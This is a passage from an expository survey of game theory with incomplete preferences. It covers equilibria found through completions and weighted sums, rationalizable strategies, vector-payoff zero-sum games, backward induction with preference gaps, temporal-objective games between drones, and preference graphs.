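Any equilibrium found using positive weights is an equilibrium of the original game, but if players cannot randomize, this method can miss some equilibria. In an example from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, player 1 can get (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3), given the other player's strategy. None is better than another, so (4, 4) is part of a pure equilibrium. Whatever the weights, the weighted average of (4, 4) is 4, while at least one of the other two averages 4.5 or more. No weights therefore make the strategy that yields (4, 4) a best reply, just as no weights put Z first in the earlier menu of X, Y and Z.

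Bade's theorem still covers this equilibrium, because a completion need not be a weighted sum. A player could rank outcomes by their lower score and break ties by the higher score. This ranking keeps all her preferences and puts (4, 4) first.

Bade showed that weighted sums are enough to find every equilibrium when each player's preferences have a concave vector representation. Suppose a firm chooses how much to produce, and each extra unit adds less than the last on every scale. A medium output then does at least as well on every scale as the average of a low and a high one, so it cannot fall into a dip like the one at (4, 4). Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues prove the same result under a weaker condition, that the payoffs a player can reach, together with all worse payoffs, form a convex set with a nonempty interior. Some equilibria may still need a weight of zero on one scale, and then one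 must check that the player cannot improve on that scale without losing on another. Strict concavity makes this check unnecessary, because the weighted sum then has only one best strategy.

Firms that care about both profit and revenue provide a more realistic case. In another example from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, two firms choose how much to produce. The first has a dominant strategy, to produce 6 units. The second has a cost of 1.82 per unit and faces these options:

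| Output | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.18 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 7.5 |

Each step up in output raises revenue and lowers profit, so all three outputs are part of an equilibrium. A weighted sum of revenue and profit favours 2 units over 1 only if revenue counts at least 3.55 times as much as profit, and favours 2 units over 3 only if revenue counts at most 0.65 times as much. No weights meet both conditions, so an economist who models the firm as maximizing a weighted sum would never predict an output of 2 units.

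Equilibria that cannot be found with weighted sums also stop being equilibria when players can randomize. An even lottery between (3, 6) and (6, 3) averages (4.5, 4.5), which is better than (4, 4) on both scales. With ordinary numerical payoffs, however, every pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players can randomize. Evren calls a pure equilibrium "randomization-proof" if it remains an equilibrium in this way. If strict preferences meet the open condition, the randomization-proof equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria that one can find by giving each player a single utility function from her set.

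Evren illustrates the problem with an academic who must book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specializes in meat, another in vegetarian food, and a third serves both, but less well. The academic cannot rank any two of the restaurants, but if the third is poor enough, tossing a coin between the first two is better than choosing the third.

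This recommendation depends on how the host compares gambles. She prefers the coin toss to the third restaurant but doesn't prefer either specialist to the third restaurant, which violates Negative Dominance from Lederman's puzzle. A player who accepted Negative Dominance and gave up independence could keep (4, 4) as an equilibrium even when randomizing is possible.

### Completing only the comparisons that matter

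Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends only on how each player compares it with her own deviations from it. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues use this fact in what they call strategic completion. They choose a reference profile x̄ and give each player i a numerical value function φᵢ such that, for every strategy xᵢ open to that player,

(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ x̄ if and only if φᵢ(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ) > φᵢ(x̄).

Here x̄₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies. If the function gives every strictly preferred deviation a higher value, then x̄ is an equilibrium of the original game whenever it is an equilibrium of the numerical game. If the function gives higher values only to those deviations, the converse also holds. The function need not respect the player's preferences between profiles in which the other players act differently, whereas Bade's completions must.

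For the two firms, the method subtracts the profit and revenue at the reference profile from those of each option, and the smaller difference is the option's score. With the middle output of 2 units as the reference, producing 1 unit scores −0.4 because revenue falls by that amount, 2 units scores 0, and 3 units scores −0.72 because profit falls by that amount. The middle output scores highest, so the method finds the equilibrium that weighted sums miss. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues interpret the function as describing a firm that focuses on whichever goal is doing worse relative to its reference level.

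In a small finite game, this method adds little to checking each deviation directly. One permissible value function scores strictly preferred deviations 1, tied ones 0 and all others −1, which only restates the definition of equilibrium. The method is more useful when there are too many strategies to check individually and the value functions can be maximized numerically. Finding all the equilibria requires repeating it for different reference profiles, with functions that respect strict preferences among a player's own options at every profile. Some preferences have no such function, such as a strict priority order over two continuous quantities, in which the second matters only when the first is equal. Bade's theorem still applies to these preferences because it does not use utilities.

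### Existence without completeness or transitivity

Games can have equilibria even if the players' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, proved this for games in which one player's choice may also limit what others can do, as prices limit what a buyer can afford. *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences* credits David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell with a similar result. When choices do not limit one another, Shafer and Sonnenschein's main conditions are:

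- Each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- A strict preference survives any small enough change to the strategies involved.
- No strategy is an average of strategies that the player strictly prefers to it.

Suppose, for example, that a single player has the cyclic preferences X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so that none of the three is maximal. She can also choose lotteries over them, and she prefers one lottery to another if a draw from the first is more likely to beat a draw from the second than to lose to it. These preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions. In equilibrium she gives each option a one-third chance, because any other lottery is as likely to lose to this one as to beat it.

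Reny (2015), in *Equilibrium in discontinuous games without complete or transitive preferences*, adapts Shafer and Sonnenschein's ideas to games in which a tiny change in strategy can have a large effect. Price competition is a standard example, because a firm that undercuts its rival by a cent may win the whole market.

The convexity conditions are also unnecessary in some games. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* (2010) studies games in which a player has more reason to raise her strategy when others raise theirs, as when firms invest in compatible products. If preferences are complete, such games have pure equilibria. If preferences are incomplete but have no cycles, the usual definitions of complementarity no longer guarantee a pure equilibrium, so the paper adds a condition called monotone closure. One application is to players with unsettled beliefs, like those in Truman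 Bewley's model.

### Potential games

Some games have pure equilibria because players who improve their own outcomes one at a time can never return to an earlier profile. An early example is Robert Rosenthal's congestion games, in which players such as drivers choose among shared resources such as roads, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many use it. *Preference graphs* (2025) describes how Dov Monderer and Shapley generalized this idea in 1996. In an ordinal potential game, a single function over profiles rises exactly when a player makes a change she strictly prefers. In a finite game of this kind, players who keep making such changes one at a time must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium.

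Park (2015), in *Potential games with incomplete preferences*, defines four versions of this idea for players with incomplete preferences and characterizes them by conditions on cycles. In one version, the generalized ordinal potential, a common ranking of the profiles only has to place the new profile higher whenever a single player changes strategy and strictly prefers the result. The smallest such ranking places one profile above another exactly when some sequence of these changes leads from the second to the first. Park shows that replacing every player's preferences with this ranking leaves the set of Nash equilibria the same. This is because no such sequence starts at an equilibrium, so the ranking places nothing above it, while at any other profile some player can make a change that the ranking places higher.

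Gaps in preferences can turn a game into a potential game by removing an improvement from a cycle. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to show the same side and the other wants them to differ, so in every profile one of them would rather switch, and these switches form a cycle. Suppose the first player cannot rank matching and not matching when the other shows heads. This breaks the cycle, and the profile in which the first player shows tails and the second shows heads is a pure equilibrium. If we fill the gap with the first player's original preference for matching, the cycle returns and no pure equilibrium exists.

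### Prediction with more equilibria

A player has reason to leave a profile only for an outcome she strictly prefers, so games in which players can rank fewer outcomes tend to have more equilibria. If no player can rank any of the outcomes she could reach by changing only her own strategy, every profile is an equilibrium. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade notes this abundance and hints that the usual ways of narrowing down equilibria are less promising here. One of these is perfection, which requires an equilibrium to withstand small mistakes by the players.

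The remaining equilibria also differ in whether players have a reason to follow them. At TR, each player has a reason to follow the equilibrium if they expect the other to. At BL, player 1 has no reason to switch to T but no reason to stay with B either. Player 2 should choose L only if B is at least as likely as T, and player 1's preferences give no reason to expect that. Ordinary mixed equilibria have a similar weakness, since a player who is indifferent between two strategies has no reason to choose them with exactly the required probabilities. Gaps extend this weakness to pure equilibria, and a small improvement to the alternative would break a tie but need not close a gap.

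The larger set is less of a problem if preferences look incomplete only because an observer doesn't fully know them. Players who know their own and each other's complete preferences may have good reasons to stay at BL, and by Bade's theorem the observer has listed exactly the profiles that could be equilibria. The observer can also use the list to work out what else to find out. Shapley and Rigby remark that equilibrium sets limit the range over which one must compare the weights of different components. In the example, the observer only needs to know whether w is above 1/2 to determine the pure equilibria.

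Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, assume instead that the players themselves have incomplete preferences. They argue that a player who cannot rank her equilibrium strategy against another has no clear incentive to keep to it, which makes equilibrium even more questionable than in games with complete preferences. They therefore study rationalizable strategies, which do not require players to expect any particular equilibrium.

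## Rationalizable strategies, guaranteed outcomes and games played in stages

An alternative to looking for an equilibrium is to ask which strategies a player could sensibly choose without knowing what the others expect, or what she can guarantee whatever they do. If the players move in turn, one can also reason backwards from the end of the game, although incomplete preferences disrupt the usual way of doing this.

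### Rationalizable strategies

Kokkala and colleagues assume that a player does not assign probabilities to the others' choices and has only a set of strategies she thinks they might use. They argue that one can hardly assume players have preferences over lotteries if they cannot rank all the outcomes. One strategy dominates another if she strictly prefers its outcome against every combination of the others' strategies in her set. A rational player avoids dominated strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it when everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

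In their example, player 1 chooses the row. The table shows how she ranks the three outcomes within each column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | best | worst | unranked |
| Middle | second | second | unranked |
| Bottom | worst | best | unranked |

In every row, player 2 prefers Centre to Right but does not rank Left against either.

1. Centre dominates Right, so player 2 never chooses Right.
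2. Player 1 therefore expects Left or Centre. Her ranking in one column is the reverse of her ranking in the other, so no row dominates another.
3. Player 2 has no preference between Left and Centre, so there is nothing more to eliminate.

All three rows are rationalizable, as are Left and Centre. Middle is not part of any pure equilibrium, because player 1 would switch to Top if she were sure of Left and to Bottom if she were sure of Centre. But if she is unsure, Middle is a reasonable choice, since neither Top nor Bottom is better than Middle in both columns.

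In finite games, this repeated elimination leaves exactly the rationalizable strategies, and each player always has at least one. An infinite game may have no rationalizable strategies. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, each round of elimination removes the smallest remaining number, so every number is eventually eliminated.

Kokkala and colleagues also describe the result without elimination. Sets of strategies, one for each player, are mutually nondominated if no strategy in them is dominated for a player who expects the others to choose from their sets. Every strategy in such sets is rationalizable, because the players can all expect one another to stay within them. Merging several mutually nondominated collections gives each player more possibilities to consider, which makes dominance harder, so the merged sets are mutually nondominated too.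 A largest collection therefore exists, and it contains exactly the rationalizable strategies.

This explains why learning more about preferences never adds strategies. Extra preferences can create dominance but cannot remove it. Strategies that are mutually nondominated with the extra preferences were also mutually nondominated without them, so they already belonged to the largest collection. In the example, suppose we learn that player 2 prefers Left to both alternatives in every row. Player 2 then chooses Left, and player 1 chooses Top. An analyst who starts with only the preferences she is sure of will not wrongly exclude any strategy.

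She may include too much, however, as a game with the same structure as another of their examples shows. Player 1 ranks the eggs among themselves and the albums among themselves, but cannot rank any egg against any album. Player 2 might choose either column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A | A+ |
| Middle | B+ | B |
| Bottom | A− | B− |

Top is better than Bottom only in the left column, and Middle is better than Bottom only in the right, so Bottom is rationalizable. But every completion of player 1's preferences rules it out. If B+ ranks above A−, Middle is better than Bottom in both columns. If not, A+ ranks above B−, and Top is better than Bottom in both. By Bade's theorem, every equilibrium is an equilibrium of some completed game, but a rationalizable strategy may not be rationalizable in any completed game. Choosing Bottom also looks like a mistake, because whatever probabilities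 player 1 assigns to the columns, one of the other rows has higher expected utility under each of her utility functions. Someone who accepts Levi's E-admissibility would therefore reject Bottom.

The method can also leave a wide range of possibilities. Kokkala and colleagues consider two firms that care about both profit and sales, with a unit cost of 1 and a market price of 2 minus their total output. Without information about how the firms weigh the two goals, any output from 0 to 1 is rationalizable. Both firms might produce 1 unit, which drives the price to zero. If a unit of profit is worth at least α units of sales to each firm, and α is above 1, the range narrows to

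1/3 − 1/(3α) ≤ output ≤ 1/3 + 2/(3α).

With α = 10, each firm produces between 0.3 and 0.4. As α grows, the range narrows to the single value 1/3, the equilibrium output for firms that care only about profit.

### Why vector payoffs leave no single value

In an ordinary zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value: the row player can keep her average loss from exceeding it, and the column player can guarantee an average gain of at least that much. Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, study what replaces this result when payoffs have several components. In this game of theirs, each entry lists what the row player hands over in two currencies whose relative worth is unknown:

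| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Bottom | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The row player's average losses depend on how often she chooses Top:

| Chance of Top | Average loss against Left | Average loss against Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 1/3 | (2, 2/3) | (2, 10/3) |
| 2/3 | (1, 1/3) | (3, 11/3) |

If the row player chooses Top a third of the time, she never loses more than (2, 10/3) on average. The column player can guarantee (2, 2) by choosing Left half the time, or at least (1, 3) by always choosing Right. No single payoff is both a limit the row player can enforce and an amount the column player can guarantee, so the game has no value in von Neumann's sense.

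Raising the chance of Top reduces both of the row player's losses against Left and increases both against Right, so no strategy is at least as good as another against every reply. Hamel and Löhne therefore compare sets of losses. Each strategy's set contains every average loss the column player could inflict, together with all smaller losses. One strategy is better than another if its set lies strictly inside the other's. A one-third chance of Top is better than a two-thirds chance, since every loss up to (2, 10/3) is also below (3, 11/3). When the chance of Top is below one third, the column player can choose between losses that the row player cannot rank, and the sets no longer fit inside one another.

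The row player should therefore choose Top at most a third of the time. By the same method, the column player should choose Left at most half the time. These ranges leave each player many strategies, but they rule out those that give worse protection than another available strategy.

In an older approach, a player guards against the worst result in each component separately. Always choosing Bottom then counts as risking a loss of (3, 3), even though the two losses always add up to 4. Hamel and Löhne reasonably regard this as too conservative.

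Shapley's equilibria do not provide the missing guarantees either. Consider another game, again with the row player's losses:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Top and Left form an equilibrium. So do the mixed strategies in which the row player chooses Top a quarter of the time and the column player chooses Left three quarters of the time. But if the row player follows the first equilibrium and the column player the second, the average loss is (0.75, 0), and the column player would do better by always choosing Left. In ordinary zero-sum games, combining strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium. A version of this game shows that this does not hold for vector payoffs, contrary to what Aumann believed. Bottom and Left also form an equilibrium, although choosing Top a quarter of the time would protect the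 row player strictly better than always choosing Bottom.

Hamel and Löhne prove that every finite game of this kind has a pair of strategies that is both protective and in equilibrium. They add up the components to get an ordinary zero-sum game with value t, and take an optimal strategy for each player. If either player has a better-protected strategy, they replace the optimal one with it. The row player's total loss then cannot exceed t, and the column player's total gain cannot fall below it. The total is therefore exactly t, and neither player can improve one component without worsening another. In the first game, t is 4, and in one such pair the row player always chooses Bottom and the column player always chooses Right.

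### When someone else makes the second choice

In *Two-stage decision making with set relations*, Hamel (2026) applies set comparison to decisions in which one person picks a menu and someone later picks an item from it. How to compare menus depends on who makes the second choice.

- If the second chooser has the same preferences, menu M is at least as good as menu N when every item in N has an item in M that is at least as good. Adding options never makes a menu worse.
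- If the second chooser has the opposite preferences, M is at least as good as N when every item in M is at least as good as some item in N. Removing options never makes a menu worse, provided something is left.

Suppose one menu contains only A+ and another contains A and B. Someone who will choose from the menu herself cannot rank the two menus, because she cannot rank A+ against B. If an opponent will choose, she prefers the menu with only A+, because the opponent could pick A from the other menu, which she likes less than A+. Whether a person can rank two menus can therefore depend on who will choose from them, even if her preferences between the items stay the same.

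The problem is harder when the two choosers' preferences agree only in part. The second chooser might even give up an advantage to punish the first. Hamel finds that the right procedure then depends on what the first chooser knows or believes about the second, and considers games between such players largely unexplored.

For games with simultaneous moves, Hamel distinguishes worst-case equilibria, in which each player limits the damage others can do, from Shapley equilibria, in which each player responds well to the other's actual strategy. Players can safely combine strategies from different worst-case equilibria, and the result is sometimes no worse than a Shapley equilibrium, so it is unclear which to recommend. As a compromise, Hamel suggests that a player first work out which strategies best protect the opponent and what she could achieve by responding well to them. She then chooses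 a protective strategy of her own that leaves those results possible, though she cannot be sure that the opponent will reason the same way.

### Backward induction with gaps

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that every finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves has an equilibrium. The proof uses backward induction, working from the last decisions to the first. Le Roux (2006), in *Non-Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Sequential Game over Partial Order*, shows that this method can fail when payoffs are only partially ordered.

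A counterexample needs only one player and has the form of the single-sweetening tree, where the player can take A now or move on and choose between B and A+. Backward induction permits choosing B at the second choice, and then permits taking A at the first rather than moving on to B. The result is not an equilibrium, because the player could have had A+, which they prefer to A.

Le Roux repairs the method by letting a strategy include both branches when neither is better, so a strategy leads to a set of possible outcomes. One set counts as better than another if each of its members is at least as good as every member of the other, and strictly better in at least one case. With these definitions, backward induction always produces an equilibrium. Le Roux proved this with the proof assistant Coq for games with two options at each decision.

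The drawback of this repair is that Le Roux's equilibrium does not protect a player from dominated outcomes. In the counterexample, the player keeps both branches open at both choices, so the possible outcomes are A, B and A+. Switching to A+ for certain does not count as an improvement, because A+ is not at least as good as B. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium even though it may lead to A, which the player could have improved on.

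A simpler repair is to complete the preferences before reasoning backwards. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) shows that this works whenever preferences have no cycles. Reasoning backwards then gives an equilibrium of the original game and of every part that begins at a later decision, because removing the added preferences only removes reasons to deviate. If the player ranks A+ above B above A, she moves on and takes A+. If she ranks B first, she moves on and takes B. The original method failed because it allowed B to be chosen over A+ and then A to be chosen over B, which no single completion allows.

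The paper also proves the converse, that if every finite game over a set of outcomes has an equilibrium, the players' preferences are acyclic. *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2013) extends the existence result to many games that can go on forever, provided that no player has an endless sequence of better and better outcomes.

### Goals that unfold over time

A delivery drone's goals may concern which packages arrive, in what order, and whether it avoids certain areas. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) studies games between two players with such goals. It builds on an earlier paper, *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, in which players take turns and chance plays no part. In both papers, moves take the game from one state to another on a graph, and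 each player partially ranks goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually deliver package 1".

A single course of play can satisfy several goals, so the method also needs to track which goals the players have met. It uses an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as the game proceeds. Combining the automaton with the graph produces a larger game in which comparing two courses of play only requires comparing their final states.

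The method then gives each outcome a rank. The maximal outcomes, those to which the player prefers no other, have rank 0. If we remove these, the maximal outcomes among the rest have rank 1, and so on. A strictly preferred outcome always has a lower rank, but a lower rank does not imply a preference. Among A+, A and B, for example, A+ and B have rank 0 and A has rank 1, although A and B are incomparable for the player. Rank therefore works like Aumann's one-way utility with the sign reversed. It also depends on which outcomes are possible, since A would have rank 0 if A+ were impossible.

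Each player looks for a strategy that guarantees the lowest possible rank whatever the opponent does. The algorithm checks whether the player can force an outcome of rank 0, then of rank 1 or lower, and so on until it finds a rank the player can guarantee. If the game involves no chance, the running time is proportional to the size of the combined game times the highest rank. When chance is involved, the player must force the result with probability one, and the time grows with the square of the game's size. This takes much less computation than working with a whole set of utility functions. But the combined game can be large. For example, tracking which of n packages have arrived may require 2ⁿ automaton states.

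Kulkarni and colleagues test the method on a five-by-five grid, where one drone has ten rounds to deliver packages while another tries to stop it. Each move reaches the intended square with probability 0.8. The delivery drone prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both packages 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them. It does not rank package 1 against packages 2 and 3 together. From three starting squares, the opponent can prevent every delivery. From the other permitted squares, the delivery drone can guarantee a rank of 0.

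Both papers also claim that if the players have exactly opposite preferences, any two strategies with the best guaranteed ranks form an equilibrium. In the version with chance, players judge strategies by their worst possible outcomes. The proofs assume that an outcome's ranks for the two players always add up to the same number, which is false when preferences have gaps. Suppose player 1 prefers A+ to A to A−, and B+ to B, but does not rank eggs against albums, while player 2 has the opposite preferences:

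| Outcome | Rank for player 1 | Rank for player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A− | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B+ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 can take A or B, or pass the move to player 2, who then chooses A+, A− or B+. By taking A or B, player 1 guarantees a rank of 1, which is the best possible guarantee. Player 2 cannot guarantee better than 1 either, because player 1 might take A, so planning to choose B+ also gives the best possible guarantee. But if player 1 takes B and player 2 plans to choose B+, player 1 would rather pass, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

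Despite the error, such games still have an equilibrium if they must end within a fixed number of moves and chance plays no part. Completing the preferences and reasoning backwards produces one. In this example, one equilibrium has player 1 taking A while player 2 plans to choose A−. The algorithm still finds the best guaranteed rank, but two strategies with that guarantee may not form an equilibrium.

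When the players have the same preferences, any pair of strategies that leads to a maximal reachable outcome is an equilibrium. The earlier paper also states the converse, that every equilibrium leads to such an outcome, but this is too strong. Player 1 might stop at a mediocre outcome because player 2 plans to choose a terrible one, even though player 2 could instead choose a third outcome that both prefer. Neither player can get a better outcome by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

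Players whose preferences only partly agree may depend on each other's goodwill. In one of the earlier paper's examples, drone A can achieve its favourite result, delivering package 1 first, without help. Drone B cannot deliver anything in time on its own, and would most like package 2 to arrive before package 1. If drone A is willing to help when doing so does not worsen its own result, drone B hands it package 2, and drone A delivers package 1 and then package 2. This improves drone B's result from rank 2 to rank 1.

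## Preference graphs of normal-form games

The preference graph of a game contains exactly the comparisons that decide which profiles are pure Nash equilibria. Its nodes are the pure strategy profiles. An arrow runs from profile p to profile q if, for some player i,

p and q differ only in i's strategy, and q ≽ᵢ p.

If the player is indifferent, arrows run both ways. If no player is ever indifferent, each pair of profiles has at most one arrow.

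### Two small graphs

In matching pennies, player 1 is the one who wants the coins to match. In the simplest coordination game, both players want them to match. HT means that player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails.

| Who can make the change | Profiles compared | Arrow in matching pennies | Arrow in the coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | HH and TH | TH → HH | TH → HH |
| Player 1 | HT and TT | HT → TT | HT → TT |
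| Player 2 | HH and HT | HH → HT | HT → HH |
| Player 2 | TH and TT | TT → TH | TH → TT |

The arrows of matching pennies form a cycle, from HH to HT to TT to TH and back to HH. In the coordination game, every arrow ends at HH or TT. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames point out in *Preference graphs* that one can draw both graphs from the rules, without inventing payoffs.

If there are no ties, the pure equilibria are the nodes that no arrow leaves, since an outgoing arrow is a change that some player wants to make. The coordination game has two such nodes and matching pennies has none. When preferences are complete, a game is an ordinal potential game exactly when its graph has no cycles. A finite graph without cycles has a node that no arrow leaves, so these games have pure equilibria.

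If a player's first strategy dominates her second, every arrow between them in the preference graph points towards the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other, and all four arrows point towards informing. Because the graph shows dominance, it contains all the information needed for the elimination procedure of Kokkala and colleagues.

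Without ties, two-player games with two strategies each have only four graphs, apart from relabelling. Besides the two above, there is one in which both players have a dominant strategy and one in which only one player does. Biggar and Shames prove that if every two-by-two part of a larger two-player game has one of these last two graphs, then removing dominated strategies one after another reduces the game to a single profile.

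Other authors call the preference graph the response graph or the better-response graph, and *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) calls it the "improvement graph". Biggar and Shames avoid "response" because it suggests a sequence of moves, whereas the arrows show only what players prefer.

Unlike the preference graph, the best-response graph keeps only the arrows that lead to a player's best available strategy. It is less suitable for incomplete preferences, because a player who cannot rank her options may have no best strategy even when one is strictly better than her current strategy. It can also mislead when preferences are complete. Biggar and Shames give a zero-sum game whose best-response graph contains a cycle of four profiles that no arrow leaves. The preference graph has further arrows that lead from this cycle to the game's pure equilibrium.

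### Which gaps change the graph

A graph can represent a partial ranking by leaving out some arrows. Biggar and Shames suggest this but leave the details to future work. The basic consequences follow from the definition:

1. Suppose two profiles differ in the strategies of two or more players. No player's attitude to this pair appears in the definition, so a gap between them leaves the graph unchanged.
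2. Suppose they differ only in player j's strategy. The definition uses j's attitude and nobody else's, so a gap in another player's preferences again changes nothing.
3. Suppose they differ only in player i's strategy and i has a gap between them. Then neither q ≽ᵢ p nor p ≽ᵢ q holds, so there is no arrow in either direction.

Most of the pairs of profiles that a player might be unable to rank therefore don't affect the graph. In matching pennies, player 1 could compare six pairs, but only two affect the graph. A game with five players and three strategies each has 243 profiles, which form 29,403 pairs. Only 243 of those pairs differ in a given player's strategy alone. She could be unable to rank the other 29,160 and the graph would still have all its arrows.

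The graph leaves out some of the players' preferences. Both suspects in the prisoner's dilemma would rather both stay silent than both inform, but no arrow connects these profiles because they differ in both players' strategies. The graph therefore shows what players would do but not how well they would fare. Biggar and Shames note that any profile of any game can be given the highest total payoff without changing what any player gains or loses by switching strategies. This can be done by choosing two players and adding a large sum to each one's payoff whenever all of that player's opponents play their part of the profile.

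A gap that removes an arrow can create an equilibrium. For example, in the earlier version of matching pennies with a gap, the arrow from TH to HH is missing, so TH is a pure equilibrium. Removing arrows can never destroy a pure equilibrium, because a node with no outgoing arrows will still have none.

Gaps in preferences also weaken the link between acyclic graphs and potential games. An ordinal potential must rise exactly when a player makes a change she strictly prefers. Suppose a game's only player chooses among the egg with a dollar (A+), the egg (A) and the album (B), and the graph has a single arrow, from A to A+. The graph has no cycle, but an ordinal potential would have to give B the same value as both A and A+, even though A+ must have a higher value than A. Only the generalized ordinal potential that Park uses still exists, since it may rise even when the player has no strict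 preference.

### Games with any preference relation

Le Roux (2007) had already defined games without payoffs in *Discrete Non Neterminism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games*. An abstract strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, a function from strategy profiles to outcomes, and a binary relation for each player that represents her preferences over outcomes. The relation need not be complete, transitive or even acyclic. A strategy profile is again a Nash equilibrium if no player prefers to deviate.

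Le Roux, Lescanne and Vestergaard (2008), in *Conversion/Preference Games*, build a graph from such relations. They distinguish the moves a player can make from the situations she prefers, and draw an arrow, which they call a change of mind, wherever she can move to a situation she prefers. In a normal-form game, a player can change her own strategy in any way, so the arrows are those of the preference graph. Other games can restrict the moves. In one example, two players each move a token along the edges of a square, and both want the tokens at opposite corners. The game has 12 situations, of which 4 are equilibria. If the tokens can move only clockwise and each player wants to stay well ahead of the other, no situation is an equilibrium and the players chase each other forever. Le Roux and colleagues count this perpetual motion as an equilibrium too, and treat the cycle in matching pennies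 the same way.

### A missing arrow is not a tie

In Le Roux's games, two outcomes that a player does not rank are simply unrelated, whether they are tied or incomparable. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2012) likewise draws an arrow only for a strict improvement. A tie and a gap then look the same. They look different if arrows stand for weak preference, as they do here and in *Preference graphs*:

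| The player's attitude to the two profiles | Arrows for weak preference | Arrows for strict preference only |
|---|---|---|
| strict preference | one | one |
| indifference | one each way | none |
| preferential gap | none | none |

Suppose a single player chooses between the egg (A) and the album (B). If she is indifferent, arrows run in both directions between them. If she has a gap, there are no arrows. When the sweetened egg (A+) is added and she is indifferent between A and B, arrows lead from both to A+, and only A+ has no arrow leaving it. If she instead has a gap between A and B, no arrow leaves A+ or B. The options with no arrow leaving them are her maximal options, so the graph of a one-player game reproduces the sweetening test.

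Drawing a tie as two opposite arrows gives a pure equilibrium an outgoing arrow whenever some player has an equally good alternative. To find such equilibria, one has to ignore every pair of opposite arrows.

Biggar and Shames warn against treating a lack of information about a player's preferences as indifference. Setting u(a) = u(b) asserts that each option is at least as good as the other, when the modeller doesn't know whether either claim is true. They remark that even choosing the direction of the arrow between the options arbitrarily would assume less. That may be true if the player has complete preferences that the observer doesn't know. But if the player cannot rank the two options, an arbitrary arrow attributes to her a reason to move that she does not have, which may remove an equilibrium.

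### What mixed strategies need

Le Roux tried to extend abstract strategic games to mixed strategies, and described the attempt as mostly a failure. The example has the same graph as matching pennies. Its four outcomes are o₁ to o₄, and player 2 prefers o₁ to o₂ and o₄ to o₃:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | o₁ | o₂ |
| Bottom | o₃ | o₄ |

Suppose player 1 chooses Top half the time and player 2 considers lowering the probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/3. This moves probability from o₁ to o₂, which is bad for her, and from o₃ to o₄, which is good. Her preferences do not determine which change matters more. Le Roux concludes that she prefers neither mixture, and the same reasoning applies to player 1. Every profile in which both players give each of their strategies positive probability is therefore an equilibrium.

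Numerical payoffs would settle the question, but the answer depends on the payoffs. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies wins 3 by showing tails against heads and 1 by showing heads against tails, and otherwise gets nothing. She is indifferent between her strategies only if player 1 shows heads a quarter of the time, rather than half the time as in the usual version. The graph is the same in both versions. Varying both players' payoffs can produce any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Le Roux's large set of equilibria therefore contains exactly the mixed equilibria of all the numerical games with this graph. The set accurately describes what the arrows imply, but it is not a useful prediction.

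Le Roux instead drops the probabilities and specifies only which strategies a player might use. If each player's preference is a strict partial order, there is always an equilibrium consisting of one set of strategies per player, where every strategy in a player's set is a reasonable reply to the others' sets. Repeatedly discarding unreasonable strategies finds these sets in polynomial time. To test whether this gives useful advice, Le Roux considered all two-by-two games in which every payoff is 1 or −1. Choosing at random from the equilibrium sets earns 3/8 on average, compared with 0 for choosing at random from all strategies.

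### Sink equilibria and Shapley's game

A prediction can be a set of profiles, such as a sink equilibrium. The profiles in a sink equilibrium are all reachable from one another along the arrows, and no arrow leaves the set. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a walk along the arrows must eventually enter a set it cannot leave. If there are no ties, a pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005 for best-response graphs.

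The standard example comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1964. The table shows typical payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

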